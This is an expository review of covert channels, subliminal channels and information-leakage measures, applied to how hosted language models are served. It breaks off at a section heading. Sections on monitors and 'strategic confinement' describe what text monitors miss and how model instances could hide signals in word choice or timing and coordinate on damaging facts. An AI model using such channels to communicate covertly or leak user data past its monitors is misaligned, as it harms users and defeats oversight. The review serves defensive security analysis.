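# Unintended information channels in neural networks and the risk of hidden signalling

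## Covert channels and how a language model is served

A covert channel is a path that carries information between two parties but was not designed for communication. Computer security researchers have studied covert channels since 1973, first on machines that several programs shared and later in networks and cloud services. Language models raise the same problem. A company that offers a model runs many people's requests on the same hardware at once, and one request can slightly change how fast, or even how precisely, the hardware computes another. Models also write text that could be worded in many equally good ways, and the choice of wording can carry a message.

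### Lampson's bill

A program can leak confidential data through an ordinary output such as a bill. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs a program, the service, that belongs to someone else. The service must read the customer's confidential data, but its owner must not learn that data. The service also sends its owner a bill for the customer's use, and a service designed to leak can encode some of the data in the amount.

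If the customer would accept any whole-dollar bill from $40 to $47, the service can choose among eight amounts. Since 2³ = 8, its choice can carry up to three bits, enough to answer three yes-or-no questions about the customer. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the form of the bill would limit the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. He proposed having the customer calculate the bill, which the service could reject but not change.

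Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the task of preventing a program that handles confidential data from passing it to anyone unauthorised. He noted that a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers at least has them as evidence.

Half a century later, *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisited the billing example with language models in mind. In this version, the billing code sits inside a large proprietary program, so the customer cannot compute the exact amount and can only judge whether the bill looks about right. The customer is left with only an upper bound on the leak, which is the amount of information one bill can carry multiplied by the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt argues that this bound is less reassuring than it looks. If the service and its owner can both work out which fact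 about the customer would do the most damage (say, whether the customer is likely to default on a loan), a single bit is enough to convey it. The argument is theoretical and requires a sender that can pick out the damaging fact and a receiver that knows which fact the bit stands for. An ordinary billing program cannot pick out such a fact, and whether a language model can is an empirical question.

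Lampson listed other leaks besides the bill. A service with a memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write to a file that the owner reads later, or send the owner a message through the operating system. It can also exploit the rule that stops one program from writing to a file while another has it open. By opening and closing a file, the service controls whether the owner's attempt to open it succeeds. Or it can vary how heavily it uses the machine, while a program its owner is running at the same time observes the changes in speed. Other programs disturb this last signal, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code still gets the information through as long as the effect is not zero, although the rate may be very low.

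Lampson sorted these leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the system stores that the service can write and an outsider can read, and most of the leaks on the list are of this kind. Legitimate channels are messages the service is allowed to send, such as the bill. He reserved the word "covert" for paths that nobody meant to transfer information at all, and his example was the load on the machine.

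### Storage and timing

The terminology has changed since then, which makes the older literature confusing. Millen explains in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers came to count both storage channels and timing channels as covert channels, and to treat Lampson's legitimate channels as information hiding. In a storage channel, the sender changes a stored value or state that the receiver can observe. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes, and the receiver measures that time.

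The first covert channel Millen learned about was a storage channel. He had just finished a mathematical proof that an experimental secure operating system obeyed its access rules when a colleague explained that a program with access to secrets could signal to a program without access by using up the disk quota. The second program only had to notice that the disk was full. The proof was correct, but the access rules it covered did not include a full disk as a way to pass information.

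The standard example of a timing channel uses a shared processor. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a handbook for the United States government's evaluators of secure computers, describes a sender that varies how much of its allotted processor time it uses and a receiver that measures how long it waits for its own turn.

Gligor writes that there is no fundamental distinction in theory between storage and timing channels, and that the guide keeps the two names only to match the government's evaluation criteria. In practice, the difference is whether the receiver needs a clock, and a channel can change kind if the sender and receiver replace a stored signal with an agreed time. *A Taxonomy for Attack Patterns on Information Flows in Component-Based Operating Systems* (2014) quotes the researcher John Wray's conclusion that "storage nature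 and timing nature are attributes of the channel", so one channel may have both. The names remain useful because they suggest different defences. For example, removing the receiver's clock is a defence against timing channels, but it does not stop a sender from signalling by filling a disk.

Gligor draws another distinction that matters more for language models. Some channels result from a particular design decision, and a designer can remove them by making the system somewhat less convenient or compatible. Others exist because programs share a processor, a memory or the wiring between them. Gligor holds that these channels will appear under any specification as long as the sharing continues. Giving each processor its own small, fast memory reduces the contention but does not end it, since two programs can fill those memories and still compete for the shared hardware behind them.

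Whether a path counts as covert also depends on the rules in force. If a policy forbids two programs to communicate, any signal between them violates it. If the policy lets the first program send messages to the second, the same signal in that direction may be allowed, and only signals in the reverse direction are a problem. Similarly, if an operator lets two model instances (running copies of a model, each with its own context) exchange messages freely, a covert channel would only help them communicate unobserved.

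### Who intends what, and what the monitor sees

Several related terms describe leaks that differ mainly in the intentions of the parties. In a covert channel, the sender and receiver both intend to communicate, whereas in a side channel the sender leaks information unintentionally, although the physical path may be identical. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, a 2023 review of processor attacks, criticises the literature for sometimes treating the two terms as interchangeable. It describes a covert channel as having malicious parties at both ends and a side channel as having a victim at one end and an attacker at the other.

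*Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating-system design, observes that covert channels are the worst case for bandwidth because the sender and receiver collude. A cooperating sender can shape its behaviour to suit the receiver, while a victim leaks only what its normal work reveals. Experiments in which researchers control both ends therefore measure how much a path can carry with a cooperating sender, and a real victim on the same path would usually leak less.

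In steganography, by contrast, the parties have permission to communicate, and a monitor (a person or program that inspects what they do) reads everything they send. They hide a message inside something that looks ordinary. Millen's example is a picture in which the sender hides a message by altering the colour values too slightly for anyone to notice. By this definition, Lampson's bill is closer to steganography than to a covert channel, since everyone expects a bill to reach the owner.

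The subliminal channel is the hardest case for a monitor, because the monitor can check the visible message completely and still miss the hidden one. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered it while working on how to verify a nuclear test ban. One country would place instruments on another's territory to send readings home. The host country wanted to be sure that the instruments sent nothing else, and the owner wanted to be sure that the host had not forged the readings. The instruments would therefore encrypt each message in a way that proved its origin, and the host would have a key to decrypt it.

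Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, illustrates the problem with the simplest case. Suppose every reading has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same reading. The host decrypts whichever form arrives, finds the expected content and concludes that the message hides nothing, which Simmons notes is technically true. But the receiver can tell which form the sender used, and so learns one extra bit.

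In this first version, hidden bits weaken the proof of a message's origin. If a message carries *r* bits to prove its origin and the sender diverts *l* of them to hidden use, only *r* − *l* remain for the proof. With 16 such bits, a forger who guesses at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. If the sender diverts four, the chance rises to 1 in 4,096. Simmons then showed that two newly proposed digital signature schemes had spare bits, so a hidden message could be as long as the open one without weakening the proof. In the week after Simmons presented the work, J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes, which eliminated the most practical example but did not refute the principle.

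Simmons also showed that, under fairly reasonable conditions, detecting such a channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher. Checking that a message has the correct content is therefore a different task from checking that the sender had no freedom in how to produce it, and language models have a great deal of that freedom.

### One request through a model service

When a user sends a contract to a hosted language model and asks for a summary, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model in *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, has a list of 131,084 tokens. This step is deterministic (Pan and Li, *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, 2025), so the same text always gives the same tokens. All requests share the list, and none can alter it. The application may also add text, such as standing instructions or retrieved documents, so the model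 often processes more than the user sent.

The server turns each token into a vector, a long row of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (24 in EngGPT2). In each layer, attention adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens before it, so "plant" gets different numbers in a sentence about gardening than in one about factories. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both steps consist mostly of multiplications by weights, which are numbers set during training. Every request uses the same weights but only reads them, so one user cannot leave anything in them for another. Training does change the weights, and whatever it puts there reaches everyone who uses the model.

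After the last layer the model computes a score *z* for every token on the list and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is a probability distribution over the next token, with perhaps 40 per cent for "The", 25 per cent for "This", and small amounts for thousands of others. Each request has its own distribution, although the server computes it on hardware that other requests also use.

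Sampling picks one token from the distribution. The server can take the most probable one every time, but Pan and Li report that this tends to produce unnatural text. Most services therefore draw at random, often after excluding the improbable tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose unlikely ones. The draw uses random numbers from a generator on the server, and the software determines whether requests share that generator. Sampling is the closest parallel to the bill, since several next tokens are usually plausible and a reader sees only the one chosen.

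The server appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. A summary of 300 tokens takes about 300 rounds. Many current models write pages of reasoning before they answer, and they produce that reasoning in the same way.

### What requests share on the server

Attention needs two vectors for every earlier token, a key and a value. These do not change once computed, so the server stores them in the key-value cache to avoid repeating all the work on the contract for each new token. Processing therefore has two phases. During prefill, the server works through the whole prompt and fills the cache. During decode, it generates tokens one at a time and adds a cache entry for each.

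The cache takes up scarce memory on the graphics processor, or GPU, the chip that does the multiplications. The Chinese company DeepSeek has worked hard to shrink it, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token for the main part of the cache, about a quarter of what the preceding model needed. At the model's maximum of one million tokens, that part still takes about 890 megabytes for a single request. Requests share this memory, and when it runs short the server may suspend one request, discard its cache and rebuild it later.

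Requests can share the contents of the cache too. When many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions, the server can store the keys and values for that text and reuse them. It then skips part of the prefill, and the answer starts sooner. The stored entries outlive the request that created them, which makes them a state in the sense of a storage channel, even if a user would notice them only through response times. To save disk space, DeepSeek's system omits one part of the cache from storage and reconstructs it approximately when needed. The company found the loss of quality negligible, but the rebuilt numbers differ slightly from the originals.

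Batching is the most direct form of sharing. A GPU works efficiently only on large quantities of data, so the server stacks the vectors of many requests and processes them together. Under continuous batching, the server updates the group after every round, replacing finished requests with waiting ones. In exact arithmetic, the other requests in a batch don't affect the content of an answer. This would satisfy noninterference, the property that one party's inputs don't affect anything another party can observe, if users could observe only content, but they can observe more than that.

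But a user can also observe time. *Asymptotic Optimality of $c\mu$-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) reports tests on an Nvidia H800, a data-centre GPU, in which the duration of a round grew roughly in a straight line with two quantities. One is the volume of cached entries that the GPU reads for the batch, the other the number of prompt tokens it processes in that round. In symbols,

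$$t \approx a + b\,n_{\mathrm{kv}} + c\,n_{\mathrm{pf}}$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are constants for a given model and machine. Both quantities are totals over the whole batch, so that a stranger's long prompt lengthens the round in which the contract's summary gets its next token. The structure is that of Gligor's shared processor. How much anyone could learn from it is a separate question, and the formula alone does not answer it.

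Before a request joins a batch, it waits in a queue, which is also shared. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, one long job can delay many short ones behind it. Large services run several copies of the model and distribute requests among them according to load, and some favor sending a request to a copy that already holds cached data it can reuse.

Many servers also use speculative decoding, which speeds up the decode phase. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. The server therefore produces predictable text faster than surprising text, so the speed of an answer depends partly on its content. The predicting and checking compete with other requests for the same processor.

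A mixture of experts divides the feed-forward network in each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This can greatly reduce computation. EngGPT2 has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses 8 billion per token when it reads a prompt and 16 billion when it writes. The choice of experts depends on the token and its context. DeepSeek's engineers found they had to balance the load separately for text and images, because the two may favour different experts. Different requests share the same experts, and their tokens arrive together. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes preventing bottlenecks at individual experts as a research question in its own right.

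Finally, to save memory and time, servers store weights and intermediate results in formats with few digits. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), the model's expert weights are stored in a four-bit format, which can represent at most 16 values before scaling, and most of its other weights are stored in eight bits. The AMD chips in that study have no circuits for four-bit multiplication, so the software unpacks the numbers as it runs.

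When numbers are stored at low precision, the order of addition can change the result. Pan and Li explain that a GPU can split up the sums in a matrix multiplication freely because addition gives the same result in any order, but this is guaranteed only when the numbers are not rounded. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing, whereas 4 + 4 = 8 and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If the software divides the work differently for large and small batches, the same request can get slightly different scores, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied. Reduced precision can therefore let batch sharing affect an answer's content as well as its timing, though it is not itself a shared resource. Researchers have since shown that some of these parts leak information.

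### What monitors read

Monitors of language models usually read the prompt, the answer and, where the operator has access to it, the written reasoning. They also read tool calls, the instructions by which a model runs a program, searches the web or sends a message. Some examine the vectors that pass between the model's layers and try to recognise what they represent. Schroeder de Witt cautions that this method finds a channel only if the observer can interpret the model's internal features, and that deliberate obfuscation can defeat it.

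A monitor that reads only text and tool calls is in the position of Simmons's host. It sees each output token but not the probability distribution behind it, so it cannot tell a random draw from a deliberate choice among plausible words. It also cannot see how long each token took, which other requests were in the batch, whether the server found part of the prompt in the cache, which experts handled a token, or how the last digits of the calculations were rounded.

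Most of what a monitor ignores is presumably harmless, because a quantity can serve as a covert channel only if a sender can change it and a receiver can observe it. An ordinary user of a hosted model observes little beyond the answers to their own requests and how long these take, but the operator can observe more. Pan and Li list the time to the first token and the time between tokens among the standard measures of a service's performance, so operators who want to check for timing channels may already have some of the data.

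## Theory: how covert channels are found and measured

For ten years after Lampson described the problem, engineers looked for covert channels mostly by ad hoc methods and had little assurance that they had found them all. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer proposed a systematic search based on the condition that a sender must be able to change something that a receiver can observe.

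### The shared resource matrix

The analyst draws up a table. Each row is an attribute of something that several programs share, such as the size of a file, and each column is an operation that programs can perform. The analyst writes R (for "reference") where an operation reveals something about the attribute and M (for "modify") where it can change the attribute. A row with both letters is a possible channel, and a row without both needs no further work. Young, in *Detecting Covert Channels*, a university lecture, uses a small example:

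| Attribute | Create a file | Destroy it | Write to it | Read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the file exists | M | M | | R |
| How large it is | M | M | M | R |
| Its security level | M | M | | R |

All three rows contain both letters. For instance, a program that holds secrets might create or destroy a file, and another program could learn one bit by trying to read it. Young stresses that the table is only a guide to where to look, and that it applies to one system, since another may define the same operations differently.

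An operation gets an R in the table only if a program can learn something from running it. Suppose that "create" makes a new file unless one of that name already exists, in which case it does nothing. After running "create", the program knows that the file exists, but it would know this whether or not the file had existed before. It has learned nothing from the operation, so "create" should not get an R.

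Kemmerer lists four requirements for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to force it to change, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and both need a way to start communicating and stay synchronized, which may itself be a slower channel. The table helps with the first three requirements. For the fourth, the analyst has to find a workable scenario, which Kemmerer admits takes imagination and insight into the system. In a timing channel, both parties also need a clock, and the sender must be able to affect how long the receiver takes to detect a change. Young presents the method as applying only to storage channels, but Kemmerer's paper also works through a timing channel on a shared processor.

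The paper's main example is a toy system in which programs open files to read them and lock files to write to them. No program can lock a file while another has it open. Suppose one program may only read a certain file and another may only write to it. The reader can still send the writer information by opening the file, which makes the writer's attempt to lock it fail. The writer can detect the failure. The toy system has ten attributes, of which five have both letters in their rows. Kemmerer checked each case and found two that could serve as storage channels. He ruled out the others because the two programs could already communicate legally, because the sender and receiver were the same program, or because the receiver learned nothing new.

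Some channels are indirect. For example, a login operation might read the password file and update a list of active users, while another operation reads only the list. The second operation could still reveal something about a password if the changes to the list depend on the passwords. The analyst therefore adds an R for each such indirect reference and repeats the process until no new entries appear. A computer can do this, but a person must then examine the results, many of which turn out not to be channels.

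The method can be applied to a plain English description, a formal specification or the finished code, and Kemmerer recommends using it at every stage because some channels appear only in the later ones. For example, a specification may let any number of programs have a file open, while the code limits the length of the list of those programs. A program that fills the list then causes an error that others can notice. Kemmerer says that the method increases confidence but cannot guarantee that the analyst has found every channel. The analyst can miss a channel that relies on an attribute nobody thought to list, such as the rounding of a number's last digit. The method also assumes a single processor that runs one program at a time, which poorly describes a GPU working on a batch of requests.

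### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, stated which users must have no effect on which others, then asked whether the system satisfied that statement. They objected to the alternative, tracing every path along which information might flow, because it leaves the analyst with many cases that can never occur.

Their model is a machine with a set of users. Each user can issue commands, which may change the machine's state, and each user sees some output. A history *w* is a list of the commands issued so far and who issued them. Let $P_G(w)$ be the same history with every command from the group *G* deleted, and let $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ be what user *u* sees after the history *w*. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *G′* if

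$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(P_G(w)) \quad \text{for every history } w \text{ and every user } u \text{ in } G'.$$

In words, the users in *G′* see exactly what they would have seen if the users in *G* had done nothing.

With this definition, we can detect the full-disk channel from the previous section without having to think of listing disk space as a shared attribute. If we remove one user's disk-filling commands from the history, the other user no longer gets an error message. The two outputs differ, so the system fails the test.

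The definition depends on what the designer counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function includes everything the system gives its users, and note that users may get information in ways the model does not describe. If a designer leaves response times out of the model, a system can pass the test and still have a timing channel.

Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both methods to the design of a real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target. They described the covert channels they found, compared the strengths and weaknesses of the two methods, and used the comparison to set criteria for an ideal tool.

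Noninterference is also very strict, since one altered output in one possible history violates it. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explain why practical systems struggle to meet that standard. In their example, a program without clearance sends a message to a program that handles secrets. The rules allow this, and in a reliable system the cleared program confirms that the message arrived. But the cleared program can vary how long it takes to confirm, which sends information back in the forbidden direction. A filter can close the channel by replying at once, before anyone knows whether the message has arrived, but then the sender cannot tell when a message is lost. In a payroll system, the sender might reset the record of hours worked before the payroll program has read it. Moskowitz and Kang conclude that many practical systems cannot eliminate covert channels completely.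 If so, a designer needs to know how large the remaining ones are.

### Capacity

The usual measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Suppose a sender transmits a 0 or a 1 and the receiver gets the wrong value 10 per cent of the time, at random. The channel carries much less than 0.9 bits per use, because the receiver does not know which values are wrong.

Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy, written *H*. For a yes-or-no matter in which one answer has probability *q*,

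$$H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a certainty has an entropy of zero. The information that gets through a channel, called mutual information, is the receiver's uncertainty about the input *X* before seeing the output *Y*, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

The capacity *C* is the largest value of *I* that the sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each symbol. In the example, the best choice is to send 0 and 1 equally often. The receiver then starts with one bit of uncertainty. After each transmission, the receiver still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, which leaves an uncertainty of *H*(0.1):

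$$C = 1 - H(0.1) = 1 - (0.332 + 0.137) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits per use}.$$

Shannon proved that suitable codes can get arbitrarily close to this rate with arbitrarily few errors, and that no code can reliably exceed it. A long message of 1,000 bits would therefore take at least about 1,900 uses of the channel. The capacity is 0.92 bits per use with 1 per cent errors and 0.19 with 25 per cent. With 50 per cent errors it is zero, because what is received no longer depends on what was sent.

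In *Covert Channel Capacity*, Millen (1987) connected this theory to noninterference. He proved that if one user does not interfere with another, no information flows between them, provided the first user's inputs are independent of everyone else's. The reverse is false, as he showed with a machine that amounts to a two-position switch. Three users (a sender, a receiver and a bystander) can each flip the switch and see its position.

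The sender interferes with the receiver, since one flip changes what the receiver sees. But if a bystander also flips the switch, and is equally likely to do so an odd or even number of times between two of the receiver's observations, the switch's position reveals nothing about the sender and the capacity is zero. If the bystander's number of flips is odd only 10 per cent of the time, the channel is the same as in the example above and carries 0.53 bits per observation. If the receiver knows what the bystander did, the capacity is a full bit. Millen calls noninterference pessimistic because it implicitly assumes that an attacker knows or controls what every other user does.

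A covert channel's capacity depends on who else is using the system, so a measurement on an idle machine is a poor guide to its capacity on a busy one. Millen warned that different assumptions about the other users produce widely varying figures.

To get a rate in bits per second, the analyst must also know how often the parties can use the channel. This takes more work for timing channels, since a longer delay can stand for more values but also takes longer to send. Moskowitz and Kang define the capacity per unit of time as the largest achievable ratio of information to average duration:

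$$C_t = \max \frac{I(X;Y)}{E(T)},$$

where *E*(*T*) is the average time per symbol. Kemmerer's shared processor illustrates the compromise. On the assumption that switching between programs takes a millisecond and that both programs can measure microseconds, he calculated 998 bits per second for messages of one bit, 6,369 for messages of eight bits and only 243 for messages of sixteen. These are upper bounds for a machine with no other users and no variation in its timing.

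### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Department of Defense (1985) set thresholds for judging a covert channel's measured rate in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which security engineers call the Orange Book. A rate above 100 bits per second counts as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. Channels of less than one bit per second are acceptable in most settings, because removing them can be very expensive when they are deeply built into the design. Under the same guideline, systems should be able, wherever possible, to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and respond.

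These numbers were a compromise between security and cost, and even channels this slow can leak important secrets. A channel of one bit per second can carry a 128-bit encryption key in just over two minutes, or 86,400 bits in a day. At one bit every ten seconds, the key takes about 21 minutes. The guideline does not account for how sensitive the leaked bits are.

The term "bandwidth" can also cause confusion. The Orange Book gives its limits as "bandwidths", but Moskowitz and Kang object that in communication theory bandwidth is the range of frequencies a signal occupies, which is only one of the factors in capacity. For a continuous signal with random noise, Shannon's formula for capacity is $C_t = W \log_2(1 + P/N)$, where *W* is the bandwidth, *P* the signal power and *N* the noise power. Older papers on covert channels that report a "bandwidth" in bits per second usually mean a data rate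 or a capacity.

### Short messages

A capacity is a long-run average, and an attacker with a short message may not care about the long run. Moskowitz and Kang show this with a channel that carries one bit each time, without errors, but becomes slower with every use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second two, the third four, and so on, doubling each time. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

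$$C_t = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0.$$

One channel has zero capacity, yet it transmits four bits perfectly in 15 ticks. Another transmits 100 bits in the first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, although it could deliver most of a 128-bit key.

"Covert Channels - Here to Stay?" proposes adding a "small message criterion", which states how short a message a system's owner will tolerate being leaked, in how much time and with what accuracy. For a ten-bit message, the owner has to decide whether it matters if the leak takes a second or a week, and how garbled the message must be to be harmless. The paper does not supply the thresholds, which depend on how sensitive the messages are.

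The same paper calculates how much adding noise to reduce a channel can disrupt normal use. In a simplified database, an update goes through only if every user who holds a copy agrees to it. One of them can signal to the user who requested the update by agreeing or refusing, and occasional refusals by the others act as noise. If the system makes everyone refuse at random more often, the signal becomes harder to read, but ordinary updates also fail more often. With 15 users who each refuse with probability *p*, an honest update needs on average 1/(1 − *p*)¹⁵ attempts, which is about five if *p* is 10 per cent and about 640 if it is 35 per cent. This is an unusually bad case, since a single refusal blocks an update. Moskowitz and Kang also describe a device called the pump, which holds messages in a buffer and randomises the timing of confirmations around their recent average. They report that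 it lowers the covert channel's capacity without sacrificing performance, and makes it very difficult to send even a very short message quickly.

### The chance of guessing a secret

In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith questioned whether Shannon's entropy is the right measure of a leak. A secret can have high entropy and still be easy to guess. If half of all users keep the factory password and the other half choose a random 128-bit string, the entropy of a user's password is about 65 bits, but an attacker who tries the factory password succeeds half the time.

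Smith therefore started from what he called vulnerability, the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before any leak, the best strategy is to guess the most probable value, so

$$V(X) = \max_x p(x).$$

After seeing an output *y*, the attacker guesses whichever value is now most probable. Averaged over all outputs, the chance of success is

$$V(X \mid Y) = \sum_y \max_x \, p(x)\, p(y \mid x),$$

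and the leakage in bits is the logarithm of the improvement:

$$L = \log_2 \frac{V(X \mid Y)}{V(X)}.$$

*Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), a lecture course, presents the same quantity as a difference between two "min-entropies", where min-entropy is −log₂ *V*.

If a secret has four equally likely values, A, B, C and D, the initial chance of guessing it is one in four.

| What the attacker observes | Chance of a correct guess | One-guess leakage | Shannon leakage |
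|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Whether it is one of A and B | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether it is A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| The value itself | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

An attacker who learns whether the secret is A knows the secret for certain a quarter of the time and otherwise has a one-in-three chance of guessing it, which averages to one half. The two measures differ only slightly here, but the gap can be very large with larger secrets. *Source-level reasoning* (2024) retells one of Smith's examples, a program that publishes the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise publishes the number 1. If the secret is a random 64-bit number, this program leaks about 8.2 bits by Shannon's measure, slightly less than the nine bits leaked by a program that always publishes the last nine bits. But an attacker who sees the first program's output can name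 the whole secret about one time in eight, compared with about one time in 36 quadrillion for the second.

The one-guess measure also misses some leaks, because it registers a leak only if the attacker's best guess sometimes changes. For example, a patient might have one of four conditions, with probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. A signal appears in 20 per cent of patients with the common condition and 80 per cent of the rest. When the signal appears, the probability of the common condition falls from 70 to about 37 per cent, but it is still the best guess, since each of the others has risen only to about 21 per cent. The chance of a correct guess remains 70 per cent overall, so the measured leakage is zero, even though an insurer would find the signal very informative. The 2014 course points out that zero leakage does not mean that the output is independent of the secret. Min-capacity,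 which is the largest leakage over all possible starting probabilities, does detect such leaks.

Capacity measures how fast a long message can travel, while one-guess leakage measures how much a channel helps an attacker who has one attempt to guess the entire secret. Neither accounts for which part of the secret leaks.

### Strategic confinement

Schroeder de Witt argues that one well-chosen bit can do serious damage. An information-theoretic guarantee limits how many bits the owner of a service can learn about a customer, whereas a harm-theoretic guarantee limits how badly the customer can suffer. Designers often infer the second from the first, but they seldom state the assumption this requires, which is that the sender will not use its few bits to reveal the most damaging fact. That assumption is safe for an ordinary program but not for a sender that can reason about consequences.

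Schroeder de Witt argues that the two parties can agree on what the bit stands for without using up the channel. They can rely on Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without communicating because the choices stand out. For example, if both parties know that lenders care above all about default, both can expect the bit to be about default.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that, in one sense, this is just data compression with a codebook that both sides already have, and adds that the classical theory always allowed for arbitrary codes. He is concerned about how the sender decides what to keep when it compresses a large record into one bit. If the sender keeps the most harmful information, a small leak can do nearly as much damage as a large one.

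According to the paper, the older inference from little leakage to little harm still holds if at least one of three conditions is met:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

On the second condition, the paper cites studies in which language models reliably converged on the same conventions in coordination games. It also describes preliminary work suggesting that success depends on shared materials, repeated interaction and common knowledge. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but playing a coordination game is quite different from picking out the most damaging fact in a customer's file and signalling it to an accomplice.

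The third condition depends on how the harm is distributed. If a thief needs millions of records to do much damage, reducing capacity still works. If leaking one diagnosis is enough to do the damage, the capacity limit has to be extremely low, because a diagnosis that applies to 1 per cent of people has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits.

Even then, the condition as stated seems too weak. The channel with 10 per cent errors has a capacity of 0.53 bits, less than the one bit of entropy in an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact. A single use would therefore satisfy the condition, yet the receiver would be right nine times out of ten. Elsewhere the paper sets a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the damaging fact. It concedes that against a strategic sender this means removing the channel rather than reducing it.

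Covert channels are also hard to remove when the sender is a trained model. Both the matrix and noninterference start from a description of what the system does. Such a description can exist for the software that serves a model, but Schroeder de Witt points out that there is generally no complete description of a trained model itself, so nobody can check all of its behaviour in advance. He also relies on proofs that some hidden messages are undetectable under suitable assumptions.

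Schroeder de Witt expects more capable models to help the sender more than the monitor. A better monitor can find and narrow more channels, but narrowing them no longer limits harm, while a better sender chooses more skilfully what to send. He adds that an overseer who poses as an accomplice to test for hidden communication will fail if the models can verify whom they are talking to. He argues that the sender has this advantage but does not measure it. The advantage would matter less if monitors could catch the harmful action that follows the signal, and he leaves open whether they could do so in time.

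### Does existing theory already cover this?

Researchers who study quantitative information flow, the field to which Smith's measure belongs, could reply that they have weighed leaks by their value to an attacker for years. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, work with a generalisation called g-vulnerability. The analyst chooses a gain function *g*(*w*, *x*), which is the attacker's reward for taking action *w* when the secret is *x*. The vulnerability is then the expected reward from the best action:

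$$V_g(X) = \max_w \sum_x p(x)\, g(w,x).$$

The formula gives Smith's measure if the reward is 1 for guessing the whole secret and 0 otherwise. With a reward of 1 for knowing whether the customer will default, it describes the case that worries Schroeder de Witt.

The formula also helps to show how far a limit on bits can limit harm. Suppose rewards are never negative and the attacker receives one bit, taking one action on a 0 and another on a 1. Each action contributes at most what it would earn if the attacker took it in every case, which is at most what the best single action earns without the signal. So one bit can at most double the expected reward, and *k* bits can multiply it by at most 2ᵏ.

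The effect of doubling an attacker's chance of guessing correctly depends on the starting chance. One bit may double the chance of guessing a customer's entire record and still leave it negligible. The same bit can also raise the chance of guessing whether the customer defaulted from 50% to 100%. The limit of doubling no longer holds if the attacker can lose something by acting wrongly. For example, an attacker who gains 10 by acting on a correct belief and loses 10 by acting on a false one has no reason to act when the two are equally likely, because the average gain is 0. One reliable bit lets the attacker act only when the belief is correct, which raises the average gain to 5.

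Schroeder de Witt accepts that leakage and harm were already known to diverge and claims no new theory of communication. But he argues that in the existing theory the analyst fixes the gain function in advance, whereas strategic senders and receivers can choose which fact to exploit, using shared knowledge that the overseer may lack. This difference is real but limited, because an analyst could calculate the worst case over a list of all the facts that would do serious harm, without predicting which one will be chosen. A customer could probably write that list for a loan application, but it would be much harder for a company that gives a model its source code, since the most damaging fact may be a security flaw that the company has not yet found.

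## Experiments on requests processed in the same batch

In exact arithmetic, the requests in a batch do not affect the content of each other's answers. Each request has its own rows in the table that the server multiplies by the model's weights, and each row of the result depends only on the corresponding row of the input. If one user's row is (1, 2), another's is (3, 4) and the weights are 10 and 1, the results are 12 and 34, and the first user gets 12 whatever the second user sends. In attention, each token uses only the keys and values of its own request.

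In real systems, requests in the same batch can affect one another's computations in three known ways. In some mixture-of-experts models, tokens from different requests compete for limited places in each expert. Some servers round the numbers from all requests in a batch on a common scale. Most servers also add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

### Competition for places in an expert

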